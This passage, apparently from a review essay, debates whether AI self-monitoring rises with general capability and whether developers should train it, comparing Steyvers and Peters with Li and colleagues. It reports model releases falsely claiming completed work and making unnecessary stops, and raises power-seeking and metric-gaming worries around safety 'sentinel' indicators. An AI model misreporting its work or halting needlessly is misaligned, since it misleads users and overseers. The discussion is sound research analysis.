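Even so, the cards are a fair test of the inference from general capability to reliable self-monitoring, since people would apply it to successive releases like these. Capability rose from Mythos 5 to 5.1 and again to 5.2. False claims of completed work became less common from 5 to 5.1, but so did admissions of ignorance. Unnecessary stops became more common from 5.1 to 5.2. No one could have predicted from a rising index which of these changes to expect.

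### Whether to train self-monitoring directly

If general progress can't be relied on to deliver self-monitoring, developers could train for it. Steyvers and Peters favour this, mainly for users' sake. People judge how far to trust an answer partly by how confident it sounds, and models seldom express uncertainty. One likely reason is that post-training follows the preferences of human raters, who tend to mark down such expressions. Non-experts are the most likely to be misled, because they are worse at judging expertise and more easily swayed by superficial features such as the length of an answer. If a model conveyed its uncertainty accurately, users would know which answers to check and would make better decisions with its help.

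Steyvers and Peters also expect benefits for the models themselves. People use their sense of what they don't know to decide what to study next, and a model could do the same by choosing its own training material or looking for missing information. Steyvers and Peters cite work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues as evidence that such training is possible. Those researchers rewarded models for conveying their uncertainty accurately to a listener, which improved the sensitivity of the models' stated confidence.

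Li and colleagues advise developers not to train models specifically for meta-monitoring or self-image. They regard awareness as a likely prerequisite for consciousness, and they note that nobody knows what would happen if a model surpassed people on every cognitive function. Training, copying or shutting down a conscious model would raise moral questions, including whether it could consent and whether anyone owed it compensation. They also think a conscious model might be more inclined to seek power. They consider it safer to scale up other abilities without giving models a lasting picture of themselves or human-level metacognition. If researchers study such models anyway, Li and colleagues want them to keep the experiments small, brief and secure, and not to release the trained parameters.

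An advocate of training models to monitor themselves could answer that something can be necessary for consciousness without helping to produce it. A model can attach an accurate probability to its answer without any lasting representation of itself, and listing a puzzle's conditions seems even further from having experiences. Poor self-monitoring also does harm now, for instance when a patient acts on a model's confident mistake, whereas the harm from machine consciousness is speculative.

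Li and colleagues could reply that they recommend caution because the mechanism is unknown, so saying that nobody has found one does not answer them. They could add that curiosity and self-directed learning, which Steyvers and Peters count among the benefits, would make a model more independent as well as more useful.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *AwarenessBench* treats calibration and knowledge of one's limits as separate from the two functions that Li and colleagues single out. A developer could therefore reward accurate confidence, as Damani and colleagues did, without going against the specific advice of Li and colleagues, who nonetheless urge care with any training that amplifies awareness. The two sides disagree more sharply over teaching a model to keep track of its own reasoning.

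The advice also depends on the scaling question, because refusing to train a function keeps it weak only if general progress doesn't strengthen it. Li and colleagues believe that general progress won't strengthen meta-monitoring or self-image, but they base this on negative correlations, which are weak evidence. If the general-ability view is right, both functions will improve anyway, and developers who held back will have given up some of the benefits without avoiding the risk.

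Li and colleagues' one argument that doesn't depend on consciousness is that developers should use the two functions as "sentinel" indicators, which safety reviewers would watch for unexpected changes. If a model were trained on an indicator, a high score could reflect the training alone. The self-image score also depends partly on the temperature setting, so it could change even when the model hasn't. Developers could instead train models on some tests of self-monitoring and reserve tests of a different kind for safety reviews.
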